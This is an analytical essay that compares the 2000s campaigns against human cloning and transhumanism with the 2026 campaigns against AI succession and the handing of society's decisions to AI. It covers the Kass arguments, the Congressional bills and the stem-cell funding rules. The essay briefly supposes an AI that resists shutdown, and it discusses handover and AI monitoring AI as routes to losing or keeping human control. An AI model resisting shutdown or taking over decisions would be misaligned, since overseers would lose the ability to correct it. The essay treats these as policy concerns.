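# Campaigns against transhumanism in the 2000s as a precedent for opposing AI that would replace humanity

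## The two campaigns and how to compare them

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits such as ageing and present levels of intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in the 1950s, but an organised movement adopted it only towards the end of the century. Around 2000, some philosophers, officials and campaigners cited that movement's hopes as a reason to restrict biotechnology, beginning with human cloning. In the mid-2020s, some campaigners for limits on artificial intelligence argue in much the same way, citing technologists who say that AI should succeed humanity or take over its decisions. The biotechnology campaigns are old enough to have a record of wins and losses, which the AI campaigns mostly lack.

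### Transhumanists around 2000

The movement had two main groups. Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), trace the older one to 1988, when two students in Los Angeles, Max More and Tom W. Bell, launched the magazine *Extropy*. The students also founded the Extropy Institute and helped run an email list, and their followers called themselves Extropians. More drew on Nietzsche, Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, trusted the market over every kind of government, and wrote that transhumanists would "prepare the way for new species branching off from homo sapiens".

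Not everyone on the email list wanted the libertarian politics. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other views and partly to win academic respectability. Bostrom thought that individuals should be free to improve themselves and to choose genetic features of their children, but that the state should subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. Enhancement here means using medical technology to improve healthy people rather than treat disease.

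Both camps hoped for much the same things: far longer lives, greater intelligence, and eventually minds that run on computers. Some were also interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom (1998) stated the underlying political claim in *What is Transhumanism?*, observing that practically all political thinking treats the human condition as a constant and rejecting that assumption. Someone who changed enough in these ways would be posthuman, meaning a being that began as a human or descends from humans but whose capacities go far beyond any present human's.

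Transhumanists were already writing about AI. According to Bell and Taillandier, Bostrom and colleagues argued that present people have a special obligation to bring about the descendants with the highest moral capacity, whether biological or artificial. Yet Bostrom also wrote in 2002 that governments should coordinate against technologies that could destroy humankind, including advanced AI. So both the hope that machines might inherit the future and much of the worry about it have roots in the same small movement.

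### Their critics

Critics of transhumanism are usually called "bioconservatives", a label that came mostly from their opponents. It describes people who oppose, on religious, conservative or egalitarian grounds, using biotechnology to alter human nature or the human species. Bostrom's *In defense of posthuman dignity* (2005) applies the label to Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama, George Annas, Wesley Smith, Jeremy Rifkin and Bill McKibben, while granting that they are a diverse group. Suuronen's *What is Bioconservatism?* (2024) extends it further to Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas, neither of whom ever identified with conservatism.

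Kass and Fukuyama were the leading conservatives. Kass, a physician and philosopher, feared that mastery over birth, ageing and death would deprive people of their dignity. Until 2005 he chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body that George W. Bush set up in November 2001. Fukuyama, a political scientist who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea in 2004, had a more political worry. Suuronen reads him as arguing that human rights and open societies rest on a shared human nature, so altering that nature would endanger those rights.

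The critics on the left started from equality. Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, treated the matter as a human rights issue. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that supports abortion rights, feared that a market in genetic traits would revive eugenics and widen the gap between rich and poor. McKibben, an environmental writer, argued for accepting limits on remaking people, much as he had for limits on remaking nature. Habermas, a German philosopher, held that cloning and genetic engineering would damage the equality and autonomy of the people they produced.

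These camps could agree about reproductive cloning, which creates a cloned embryo in order to bring a child to birth, and heritable genome editing, which changes DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to descendants. They agreed much less about research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for study or for stem cells, without a pregnancy. This work destroys the embryo, so someone who believes that an embryo has a right to life considers it the worst of the three. A supporter of abortion rights may consider it no worse than other laboratory work. This disagreement recurs in most of the legislative history.

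### Successionism and handover

The AI campaigns object to two different ideas, which people often run together.

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the main bearer of the future. Richard Sutton, who won computer science's highest award, the Turing Award, is a clear example. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to a Wall Street Journal passage that Slashdot reproduces in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

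Handover means deliberately giving AI systems lasting authority over society's decisions while humans are still alive. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) gives the example of the blogger Scott Alexander, who, on Teslo's reading, favours building a godlike AI, making sure it is fully aligned (that it has the aims its makers intended), and then asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. People would survive but lose the final say, and Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards.

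Neither idea is quite what the Extropians wanted. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that most of Silicon Valley's enthusiasts for a posthuman future want to become posthuman themselves, by uploading their minds or merging with machines, and that many of them reject succession by a separate AI. Torres fiercely opposes both futures and thinks the term “AI successionism” lets transhumanists off too lightly. The distinction still matters here because Fukuyama was warning about people who would change themselves and their children, whereas an AI successor need not descend from humans at all.

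The online campaign group Ekō is collecting signatures for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), AI experts, artists, parents, workers and faith leaders wrote the declaration, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published it on 28 January 2026. The text, printed on the campaign's page *Say No To Reckless AI*, warns of an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself", a phrase that could cover both transhumanists and successionists. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Other groups want an AI pause, meaning a temporary or open-ended halt to developing more capable systems. Opposition to handover has so far come more from essayists such as Teslo than from organisations, but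 by November 2026 it was strong enough that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly denied favouring handover. The Center for Genetics and Society, one of the earlier critics of transhumanism, has reposted a report on a gathering in a San Francisco mansion about building AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its particular technology, the argument runs like this:

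1. Influential people want technology to carry us beyond humanity.
2. This technology is a step toward that.
3. Most people would refuse the destination if anyone asked them.
4. So governments should restrict the step now.

In the 2000s the step was cloning, embryo research, enhancement or heritable genome editing, while for AI it is usually building superintelligence. The argument can fail in at least three places.

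People who want AI to replace humanity seem to have more influence than the transhumanists did. Around 2000 the transhumanists had a magazine, an email list, an association and some academic posts. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a sympathetic survey of the movement's factions, considers which version might yet attract a mass following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York in September 2025, and concludes that the view is not fringe. But attendance is weak evidence of belief, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, went there to say that AI should remain a tool. Probably the fairest short description comes from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, who says that few people hold the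 belief but that they are in positions of great influence.

Handover seems to have more support. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks at the time, so the number is best taken as an impression. Expecting a handover is also different from wanting one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but the one he expected once superintelligence existed. A campaign that quotes him as an advocate has misread him, although his forecast may worry people just as much.

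Superintelligence is much closer to the outcome its critics fear than cloning was. Cloning copies an existing genome and does not by itself make anyone smarter or longer-lived. Critics who thought it would lead to a posthuman future had to assume that laboratories would become more skilled with embryos, that the public would get used to designed children, and that parents would then ask for improvements. Each of these steps is possible, but none is certain. Superintelligence would exceed human abilities by definition, though people who know the field disagree about whether control would pass to it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) can find no alternative that would be better than handover, except not building superintelligence. The same essay reports the view of Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, that people could stay in charge with the help of AI systems that monitor other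 AI systems.

If Mowshowitz is right, building the AI would lead to handover, and it hardly matters what anyone in the industry hopes for. Quotations from enthusiasts are evidence of their motives but very little evidence of how handover would happen, so a campaigner with a good argument about how it would happen may not need them.

*Whether the destination is bad.* Something isn't wrong just because most people would refuse it, though in a democracy their refusal may be reason enough to restrict it. Vox is surely right that the average person would find the extinction of humanity by its successors repugnant. It is less clear that they would refuse another thirty years of good health, which transhumanists also want. "Beyond humanity" covers both, and the argument is invalid if it uses the frightening sense to show that the public would refuse and the mild sense to show that a technology leads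 there. The Vox article is hostile to the successionists, but it also declines to defend the species exactly as it is, on the ground that "human" has never been a static category.

Somebody could accept everything before the word "now" but prefer to restrict enhancement when it arrives and leave cloning research alone. To answer them, a campaigner has to show that a later restriction would come too late or be impossible to enforce. That is easier to argue about an AI that might resist shutdown than about a fertility clinic.

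### Three questions for each case

The quality of an argument does not determine whether it achieves anything, such as the passage of a law. The earlier campaigns' achievements are documented, and the same three questions apply to each campaign.

*Did a restriction become law?* Only a restriction that a court or an agency will enforce counts, because that is what a campaigner for a ban on superintelligence wants. A vote in one chamber of Congress, a report by an advisory council or a non-binding declaration may matter in other ways, but does not count here.

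*Did it last?* Some restrictions are ordinary statutes, which stay in force until a legislature repeals them. Others are presidential decisions, which the next president can reverse. Several American restrictions are appropriations riders, conditions that Congress attaches to a yearly spending law. They lapse unless Congress renews them, but a rider that is quietly renewed each year can outlast a well-known presidential decision.

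*Can it be credited to the argument about a posthuman future, or to something else?* This question is the hardest to answer, because legislators vote for mixed reasons and seldom record them honestly. A law's scope gives some evidence of their motives. Legislators worried about the safety of mothers and children would ban reproductive cloning but not research cloning, and might lift the ban once the technique became safe. Legislators opposed to abortion would restrict any research that destroys embryos, whatever its purpose, but would ignore drugs that improve memory. Only the argument about a posthuman future would lead a legislature to forbid a safe enhancement that harms no embryo. If a law does not go that far, some other motive explains it at least as well, even if its sponsors talked about posthumans on the day of the vote.

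The same test works on AI proposals. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. That clause would permit a superintelligence that met these conditions of safety and consent, so the declaration could make the same demand without the sentence about the influential fringe.

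### Timeline, 1997–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Scottish scientists announce the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep; Kass publishes an essay against human cloning |
| 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2001 | The US House of Representatives votes to ban reproductive and research cloning; Bush limits federal funding of embryonic stem-cell research and sets up the President's Council on Bioethics |
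| 2002 | Fukuyama publishes *Our Posthuman Future*; Annas and colleagues propose a treaty to protect the human species |
| 2003 | The President's Council publishes *Beyond Therapy*, its report on enhancement; McKibben publishes *Enough* |
| 2005 | The UN General Assembly adopts a non-binding declaration on human cloning |
| 2009 | Barack Obama lifts Bush's limits on stem-cell funding |
| 2015 | Congress passes an appropriations rider that blocks clinical trials of heritable genome editing |
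| 2018 | The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announces the first babies born from edited embryos |
| 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute asks for a six-month AI pause |
| 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley attacks transhumanism and AI together in a speech; the Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence |
| January 2026 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the Pro-Human AI Declaration |
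| November 2026 | Amodei denies wanting to "surrender human free will" to AI, as Nash (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* |

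## The campaign to ban human cloning in the United States

In February 1997 news leaked that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's udder cell. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an egg and replaced it with the udder cell's nucleus. They then used a jolt of electricity to start the egg dividing and placed the embryo in another sheep. They transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020) recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* that people immediately began talking about designer babies and armies of cloned slaves.

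President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, although nobody was receiving any, and gave his National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to report. Without waiting for the report, members of Congress introduced legislation, including a bill that would have fined cloners $5,000. A New York legislator wanted seven years in prison, to stop "a cottage industry in the God business", MIT Technology Review reported in *Good-bye Dolly*. The magazine's columnist thought these measures were a mistake. After the first test-tube babies, objectors had kept federal money away from embryo research, and the work moved into private clinics that nobody supervised. Some of those clinics later gave women's eggs to strangers or invented their success rates.

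In June the commission reported that cloning a child was morally unacceptable "at this time" because the technique was unsafe, and it recommended a ban that Congress would review after three to five years. Leon Kass considered this recommendation nearly worthless because a ban based on safety would lose its justification once the technique improved.

### Repugnance and the first step

Kass had been arguing about cloning since 1967, when he wrote to the Washington Post against Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics who had praised its eugenic advantages. After Dolly he published an essay in The New Republic, and a longer version the next year. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) starts from the fact that most people recoil from cloning and cannot say why. Kass admits that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept things that once disgusted them. But he thinks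 revulsion is sometimes a response to a wrong that reason can't fully express. His main example is incest, which in his view is wrong mostly for reasons other than the risk of genetic disease from inbreeding. He puts cloning in the same class and concludes that its defenders must show that the revulsion is mere timidity or superstition.

It is hard to tell this kind of revulsion from the kind that wears off. Critics nicknamed the argument the "yuck factor", and BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* describes them as still attacking it more than a decade later. Kass's own history shows the difficulty. In 1971 he published an article asking whether in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the making of test-tube babies, amounted to unethical experiments on the unborn. By 1998 he counted more than 200 American clinics for assisted reproduction and treated IVF as a practice people had got used to. He could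 reply that they were wrong to get used to it, but then widespread revulsion would be evidence only when something else showed it was correct.

He also argued that any attempt at cloning would be an experiment on a child who could not consent, with a high risk of deformity. The child would be a parent's late-born twin and would grow up being compared with a life already lived. In his view, cloning would turn children into products made to a design, when parents ought to accept them as they come. He held that parents who choose a child's entire genome exercise a kind of despotism over that child. The first objection is the same as the commission's concern about safety, and the last two apply at least as strongly to genetically engineered children.

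A technique for copying people thus came to count as the first step toward redesigning them. Cloning would let parents choose a child's entire genetic make-up in advance, and Kass thought that any principle allowing this would also allow other ways of designing children. He argued that if reproductive freedom covers having the child of one's choice by any means, it also covers having an improved child. He imagines an infertile couple who ask a doctor to clone one of them. The doctor, who owns part of the cloning company, warns that cloning could strain their marriage and pass on the infertility, then offers them a catalogue of healthier and more talented donors.

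The story plausibly shows that one defence of cloning would also defend designed children, but people could allow cloning on narrower grounds. They could permit it for the infertile and still forbid designing children. Kass replied that nobody could enforce such a line, because once cloning was legal, people could do it without anyone finding out who was cloning whom.

By 2001 Kass was more interested in tactics. In June he gave a House subcommittee the full text of a second essay, "Preventing a Brave New World", in support of a bill by Dave Weldon, a Republican from Florida. In *The Ethics of Cloning*, Kass (2001) told the members that people never get to vote on whether to have a posthuman world, because the technologies that lead to it arrive one at a time, each offered as a way to avoid illness and each hard to refuse. He considered cloning an exception and called it a "golden opportunity".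 He argued that the technique was well defined and required skill, so the authorities could identify many of the likely practitioners. Few people wanted it and most opposed it. Companies had invested little in it so far, other countries were already banning it, and medicine would lose nothing important if it were banned.

These are reasons why a ban on cloning would be easy to pass, but they don't show that it would stop later technologies. To argue that it would, Kass relied mostly on precedent. He said a ban would prove that a democracy could refuse a biomedical technology, and that in future innovators would have to justify themselves.

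Kass refers to transhumanists only vaguely in the essay, as "bio-zealots" and "sci-fi enthusiasts, futurologists, and libertarians," and names none of them. The enthusiasts he quotes are established biologists, James Watson on the public's wish not to be sick and Bentley Glass, who had spoken in 1971 of every child's right to a sound genetic heritage. Kass inferred the posthuman future from where mainstream medicine was heading, so he had little need of the Extropians to make his case.

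### How a popular ban failed

Kass knew when he testified that Congress had already failed once to ban human cloning. In 1998 the Senate had two serious bills. Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein, both Democrats, proposed to ban putting a cloned embryo into a woman's uterus, which would have left research cloning legal. The Republicans Bill Frist and Christopher Bond proposed to ban creating cloned embryos at all. Anti-abortion groups could not accept the first bill. Scientists and biotechnology companies opposed the second and persuaded a dozen Republican senators to resist a vote on it.

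Almost every later bill followed one of these two patterns. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a history in the journal The New Atlantis, traces these bills and is sympathetic to a total ban.

| Year | Main sponsor | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Kennedy and Feinstein | Banned | Allowed | No vote |
| 1998 | Frist and Bond | Banned | Banned | No vote |
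| 2001 | Weldon | Banned | Banned | Passed the House 265–162; no Senate vote |
| 2001 | Greenwood | Banned for ten years | Allowed for registered researchers | No vote |
| 2003 | Weldon | Banned | Banned | Passed the House; no Senate vote |
| 2007 | DeGette | Banned | Allowed | Failed in the House 204–213 |
| 2009 | Stupak | Banned | Banned | No vote |
| 2013 | Harris | Banned | Banned | Not enacted |

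Weldon's bill passed the House in July 2001 with the votes of 63 Democrats, while 19 Republicans voted against it. Some supporters of abortion rights also backed the bill. Judy Norsigian, who co-wrote the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, testified for it and said that cloning would open the door to treating children as manufactured goods, according to the Washington Examiner's *For a Total Ban on Human Cloning*. Sam Brownback's matching bill never reached the Senate floor.

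Hardly anyone in these debates defended reproductive cloning, but the two sides disagreed about how much else to ban. Opponents of embryo research wanted a total ban, while supporters wanted a partial ban that would allow the research. Each side preferred no law to the other's ban and could block it, so neither ban passed.

Scientists preferred no law to a total ban because they hoped to take stem cells, which can grow into any tissue, from an embryo cloned from a patient, and to transplant the tissue without the patient's immune system rejecting it. Supporters of a total ban rejected a partial one, even though it would have outlawed cloned babies, because it would have let a laboratory make an embryo and then made it a crime to bring that embryo to birth. They called such bills "clone-and-kill". In 2001 Brian Kerns, a Republican congressman, tried to avoid this objection with a bill that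 banned only cloning with intent to implant and left out what should happen to embryos made for research, but it made no progress.

Kass's position hardened during these years. In the 1998 essay he had no objection in principle to research on cloned embryos beyond those he might raise to research on any embryo. He still opposed the research, wanting a "fence around the law" to keep cloned embryos out of the reach of fertility clinics. He argued that scientists who wanted their ethics taken seriously must at least agree that research could go ahead only after an absolute ban on implantation, a condition close to the Democrats' bill. He also worked for a "third way" that would ban reproductive cloning without mentioning research cloning, but found it very hard to draft. By 2001 he considered the partial ban a moral blunder and wanted the total one.

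He argued for a total ban on practical grounds, saying that nobody could enforce a partial one. He predicted that laboratories would build up hidden stocks of cloned embryos, which doctors could easily transfer into a uterus under medical confidentiality. If officials did discover a pregnancy, no agency would force the woman to have an abortion, and she would probably give birth before a court had decided anything. Supporters of research answered that the government could license laboratories, track every cloned embryo and forbid their sale, and that a doctor who broke the law could never claim the credit. Both sides were guessing about enforcement. But seeking a total ban meant that a campaign against designed children depended on also winning the more difficult dispute over embryo research.

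The bill's scope suggests that the 265 votes were not support for the argument about a posthuman future. The bill banned cloned embryos at every stage but left private laboratories free to create embryos for research by IVF, and Kass expected some anti-abortion purists to withhold their support for that reason. It also left parents free to select embryos by their genes, and scientists free to modify them. A legislator who mainly wanted to protect embryos would have restricted the research as well, while one who mainly feared designed children would have restricted genetic selection and modification. Both groups could agree on banning cloning, which was also in the news.

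### The President's Council

George W. Bush announced the President's Council on Bioethics in August 2001. In the same speech, he limited federal funding for stem-cell research. That month, Kass and Callahan (2001) complained that the public had spent weeks on stem cells and overlooked the "much more momentous" decision about cloning. Kass led the Council, which made cloning its first subject.

The Council had eighteen members, including the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, the political philosopher Michael Sandel, the columnist Charles Krauthammer and Francis Fukuyama. As they began work, The Weekly Standard recommended new essays on the "posthuman future" by Kass, Fukuyama and Council adviser Adam Wolfson as a guide to where the administration might be heading.

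The President's Council on Bioethics published *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* in July 2002. In his covering letter, Kass called cloning the first step toward genetic control over the next generation. All seventeen members who took a position wanted a permanent federal ban on reproductive cloning. On research cloning, seven would have allowed it under regulation, seven would have banned it, and three wanted a moratorium. The last two groups combined, and the Council recommended a four-year moratorium by ten to seven. The report lists Stephen Carter, a law professor at Yale, in neither the majority nor the minority.

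The American Society for Cell Biology's *Bioethics Council Releases Mixed Cloning Report* (2002) attributed that majority to late manoeuvring by opponents of the research. The society had an interest in the matter because Blackburn was a former president. The seven members who gave up a permanent ban to gain three allies made an ordinary compromise, and the Council published the original split.

The ten wanted a four-year moratorium so that scientists could gather evidence from animals and the government could review embryo research and the genetic testing and modification of embryos. The review came closest to Kass's larger worry. The moratorium would lapse after four years unless Congress acted.

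Blackburn thought the moratorium would defeat its own purpose. In a personal statement that the President's Council on Bioethics printed with the report, she argued that a moratorium is supposed to allow time to gather information, but only the banned research could provide it. Mouse diseases differ from human ones, and spare embryos from fertility clinics seldom carry the genetic disorders that researchers want to study. The physician Daniel Foster wanted to compare stem cells from adults, IVF embryos and cloned embryos, which the moratorium would also have prevented. Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer in the majority, replied that work on spare embryos and animals could still show whether cloning was needed to overcome immune rejection. Dresser's argument seems stronger on rejection, and Blackburn's on the study of inherited disease.

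Other members' positions depended on what they thought an embryo is, and neither side of that dispute required a view about posthumans. Robert George, a legal philosopher, argued that an embryo is already a whole human being at an early stage of development and so has the same claim to protection as an infant. Gazzaniga answered that a ball of some 150 cells has no brain, feels nothing and cannot develop unless someone implants it. He was also annoyed that Bush had spoken against all cloning in April, before the Council had voted.

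Neither of the Council's two proposals included the permanent ban on research cloning that Bush favoured, as CBS News noted in *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*. The White House still urged the Senate to ban all human cloning that year. Both rival Senate bills had stalled by then, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *US panel recommends therapeutic cloning moratorium*, and Congress adopted neither of the Council's proposals. The Council had warned that failing to ban reproductive cloning after such a long debate would amount to accepting that it was legal.

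### What remained in force

Without a statute, the main federal obstacle to human cloning was a 1998 letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, to the committees that oversee research on human subjects. The FDA claimed authority over reproductive cloning under existing law, and said that anyone who wanted to try it needed the agency's permission, which it would refuse while major safety questions remained. The New Atlantis objects that the FDA sent the letter only to those committees and took no action afterwards. That is a little unfair, because Greely credits the agency with stopping a cloning laboratory in West Virginia. But the FDA's reason was safety, which Kass had thought too weak to support a lasting ban.

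The states did more. By 2015, seven banned both kinds of cloning: Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Another ten banned only reproductive cloning: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey and Rhode Island. More than half the states had no cloning law. That count is eleven years old, and a few entries may have changed. Most of the early laws lasted. Of the five states Kass listed in 2001 as having a ban, only Louisiana is missing from the 2015 count.

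Some of these laws carry severe penalties, such as Michigan's, which made it a felony to clone even an embryo, with up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10 million. These laws are the campaign's clearest success in terms of enforceable law, but several predate Kass's second essay, and disgust at cloned babies or a wish to protect embryos explains them at least as well as fear of a posthuman future.

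Over time the campaign put more emphasis on protecting embryos. *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), a report by the Witherspoon Council on Ethics and the Integrity of Science published in The New Atlantis, still called on Congress to pass a total ban on cloning. It also called for a ban on creating embryos for research by any method, including IVF, which Weldon's bill had not restricted. States without their own total ban on cloning would lose federal biomedical funds.

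### Why there are no known clones

No cloned child is known to exist, but for most of the period this was because nobody could make one, not because campaigners had prevented it. Richard Seed, a physicist, announced plans to clone people but seems not to have acted on them. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, claimed pregnancies but never a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid and announced the birth of a cloned baby named Eve in December 2002. By 2004 they were claiming fourteen clones, but they never allowed an independent test. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk, who wanted only stem cells, reported cloned human embryos in 2004, but his results turned out to be fraudulent.

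Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon cloned human embryos in 2013, after years of work on more than 15,000 monkey eggs. The team used the embryos for stem cells and did not attempt a pregnancy. So for the first sixteen of the twenty-nine years since Dolly, the law and public disgust had little to prevent. In 2018 a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys, which makes the birth of a cloned human look feasible. Greely wrote in 2020 that he was surprised nobody had even announced an attempt, which he called "a real mystery".

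Many countries never banned reproductive cloning, and Greely says that the laws had hardly changed in two decades, so they can't explain why people announced plans to clone humans in 2002 and not in 2020. When the FDA closed the Raëlians' laboratory, they moved to the Bahamas. Prison may still deter scientists in countries that do have rules. He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies, was sentenced to three years, and Greely thinks this may have frightened some imitators.

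Safety is a better explanation. The Chinese team needed about 80 cloned embryos to get six pregnancies and two live monkeys. A similar rate in people would require dozens of donated eggs and many women willing to risk miscarriage, for a child who might be severely ill. No respectable clinic would try that. But danger did not stop He Jiankui, so safety can't fully explain why reckless scientists would hold back.

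Weak demand helps to explain the difference. Zavos said that thousands of people had emailed him asking for clones, but sending an email takes little effort. Most infertile couples have other ways to have a child, and Gazzaniga, in his statement, called the idea of telling a spouse "Let's go with my genes, not yours" bizarre and "socially a nonstarter". Greely points out that there are still grieving parents and vain billionaires who might want a clone. Firms clone pets and livestock for a small market, but those customers can accept many failures. Perhaps a few people want a human clone, and hardly any want one enough to accept the failures involved in making it.

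Taboo must have some effect, since a scientist who cloned a child could expect disgrace as well as fame. Yet disgust was at least as strong around 2000, when the volunteers were loudest, and cloned animals have since become fairly ordinary. The rewards of cloning changed more. From 2006 scientists learned to turn ordinary skin cells into something like embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the medical reason to master cloning. Then CRISPR, a cheap tool for editing DNA, offered ambitious people a more impressive achievement than a copy. Clonaid and Hwang had meanwhile made cloning announcements look ridiculous. This explanation is partly guesswork, but these changes account for the change in behaviour better than a taboo that was already strong.

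Later events count against Kass's decision to make his stand on cloning. He predicted that once laboratories had cloned embryos, the eugenic revolution would have begun and nobody could keep the embryos out of clinics. Mitalipov cloned human embryos in a state with no cloning law, and thirteen years later there is still no known cloned child. He Jiankui produced the first children with deliberately altered genes by using CRISPR on IVF embryos, without cloning, so Weldon's bill would not have covered his work even if he had done it in the United States. Congress blocked clinical trials of heritable genome editing in 2015 without ever having banned cloning, which weakens the defense Kass could still offer, that a cloning ban would have taught Congress how to refuse the next technology.

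## Limits on stem-cell funding and the narrow laws that passed

Congress never banned cloning, but opponents of embryo research won several smaller restrictions in the same period. None of these restrictions stopped private laboratories from destroying embryos to obtain stem cells.

| Measure | Year | What it restricts | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickey-Wicker Amendment | 1995 | Federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos | Congress kept renewing it, and it outlasted Bush's rule |
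| Bush's stem-cell rule | 2001 | Federal money for newer lines of embryonic stem cells | Obama reversed it in March 2009 |
| Weldon patent amendment | 2004 | Patents on human organisms | Congress made it permanent in 2011 |
| Human Chimera Prohibition Act | 2005 | Human-animal hybrids | Died in committee |
| Fetus Farming Prohibition Act | 2006 | Tissue from pregnancies begun to supply it, or from human embryos grown in animals | Became an ordinary statute |

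### Dickey-Wicker and the 2001 rule

In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, recommended funding some embryo research. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* describes a meeting at which NIH advisers worried that the incoming Republican Congress would restrict the funding. Congress did so the next year with the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, an appropriations rider that forbids federal spending on research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. Fear of a posthuman future can have had little to do with the rider, since Congress passed it before Dolly the sheep was cloned and it applies whatever the research is for.

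The rider left open whether the government could fund research on cells already taken from an embryo. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using money from Geron, a biotechnology company. Once extracted, the cells keep multiplying as a "line" that other laboratories can share. The health department's chief lawyer reasoned that the rider protects organisms and that a stem cell is not an organism, so the NIH could fund work on a line if private money had paid for destroying the embryo. The NIH invited proposals in 2000 but had not awarded any grants when Bush took office and put them on hold (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012).

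On 9 August 2001, in *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*, Bush (2001) announced a compromise that offered federal money for work on more than sixty existing lines, "where the life and death decision has already been made", and refused it for any line started later. Private and state money remained unrestricted. Nobody had received a federal grant for this research before, so the rule both introduced federal funding and limited it. National Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, had not wanted even this much, but in *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos* its spokesman conceded that nothing Bush did could bring back the embryos already destroyed to create the existing lines.

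Parts of the speech could have come from Kass. Bush told viewers that "we have arrived at that brave new world" of Aldous Huxley's novel, with its human hatcheries, and said that people recoil from growing human beings for spare parts. But the rule makes little sense as a precaution against Huxley's world, because cells from an embryo destroyed in July 2001 are as useful to someone who wants to redesign people as cells from one destroyed in September. The cut-off date matters only to someone who thinks that destroying an embryo is wrong and doesn't want taxpayers to encourage more of it. Bush offered only the advice of the President's Council in response to the wider worry about growing and redesigning people.

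Bush defended the rule with two vetoes. The first bill would have funded work on newer lines from spare embryos donated by fertility patients. The Senate passed it by 63 to 37, Baptist News Global reported, and Bush vetoed it on 19 July 2006, his first veto as president. The House then voted 235 to 193 to override the veto, 51 votes short of the two-thirds it needed, according to California Healthline's *Stem Cell Bill Vetoed*. In 2007 he vetoed a similar bill, which had passed the House by 247 to 176 and the Senate by 63 to 34.

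Bush defended both vetoes as protecting human embryos. In *Message to the House of Representatives*, Bush (2006) objected that taxpayers would have to fund "the deliberate destruction of human embryos". Near the end, he mentioned using technology "without becoming slaves to technology", the closest he came to warning about a posthuman future. In *Message to the Senate*, Bush (2007) repeated the objection but left out the line about technology.

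Obama lifted the rule in March 2009. Like Bush, he did not need a vote in Congress. As The New Atlantis notes, his order allowed funding only "to the extent permitted by law", so Dickey-Wicker still barred the use of federal money to destroy embryos. The NIH also excluded stem cells from cloned embryos, but this had no immediate effect because no such cells existed yet.

### What the rule did to research

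Few of the sixty lines proved very useful. Bush (2006), in *Remarks on Signing the Fetus Farming Prohibition Act*, said that 21 were being used in research eligible for federal funding, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the early lines, which made them poor candidates for treating patients. Scientists who wanted both federal grants and newer lines had to keep their federally funded work physically separate from their work on the newer lines. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, said that he was limiting his effort in the field because raising private money and equipping a separate laboratory took so much time.

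Furman and colleagues tried to measure the damage by starting with sixteen papers that an NIH report of June 2001 had treated as the foundations of research on human embryonic stem cells. For each year up to 2007, they counted the later papers that cited those sixteen and sorted them by whether the main contact author worked in the United States. Science was already spreading to other countries, so a falling American share alone would prove little. They therefore made the same count for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that no new funding rule affected. They estimated the damage as the decline in American papers relative to foreign ones in stem cells, beyond any such decline in RNA interference.

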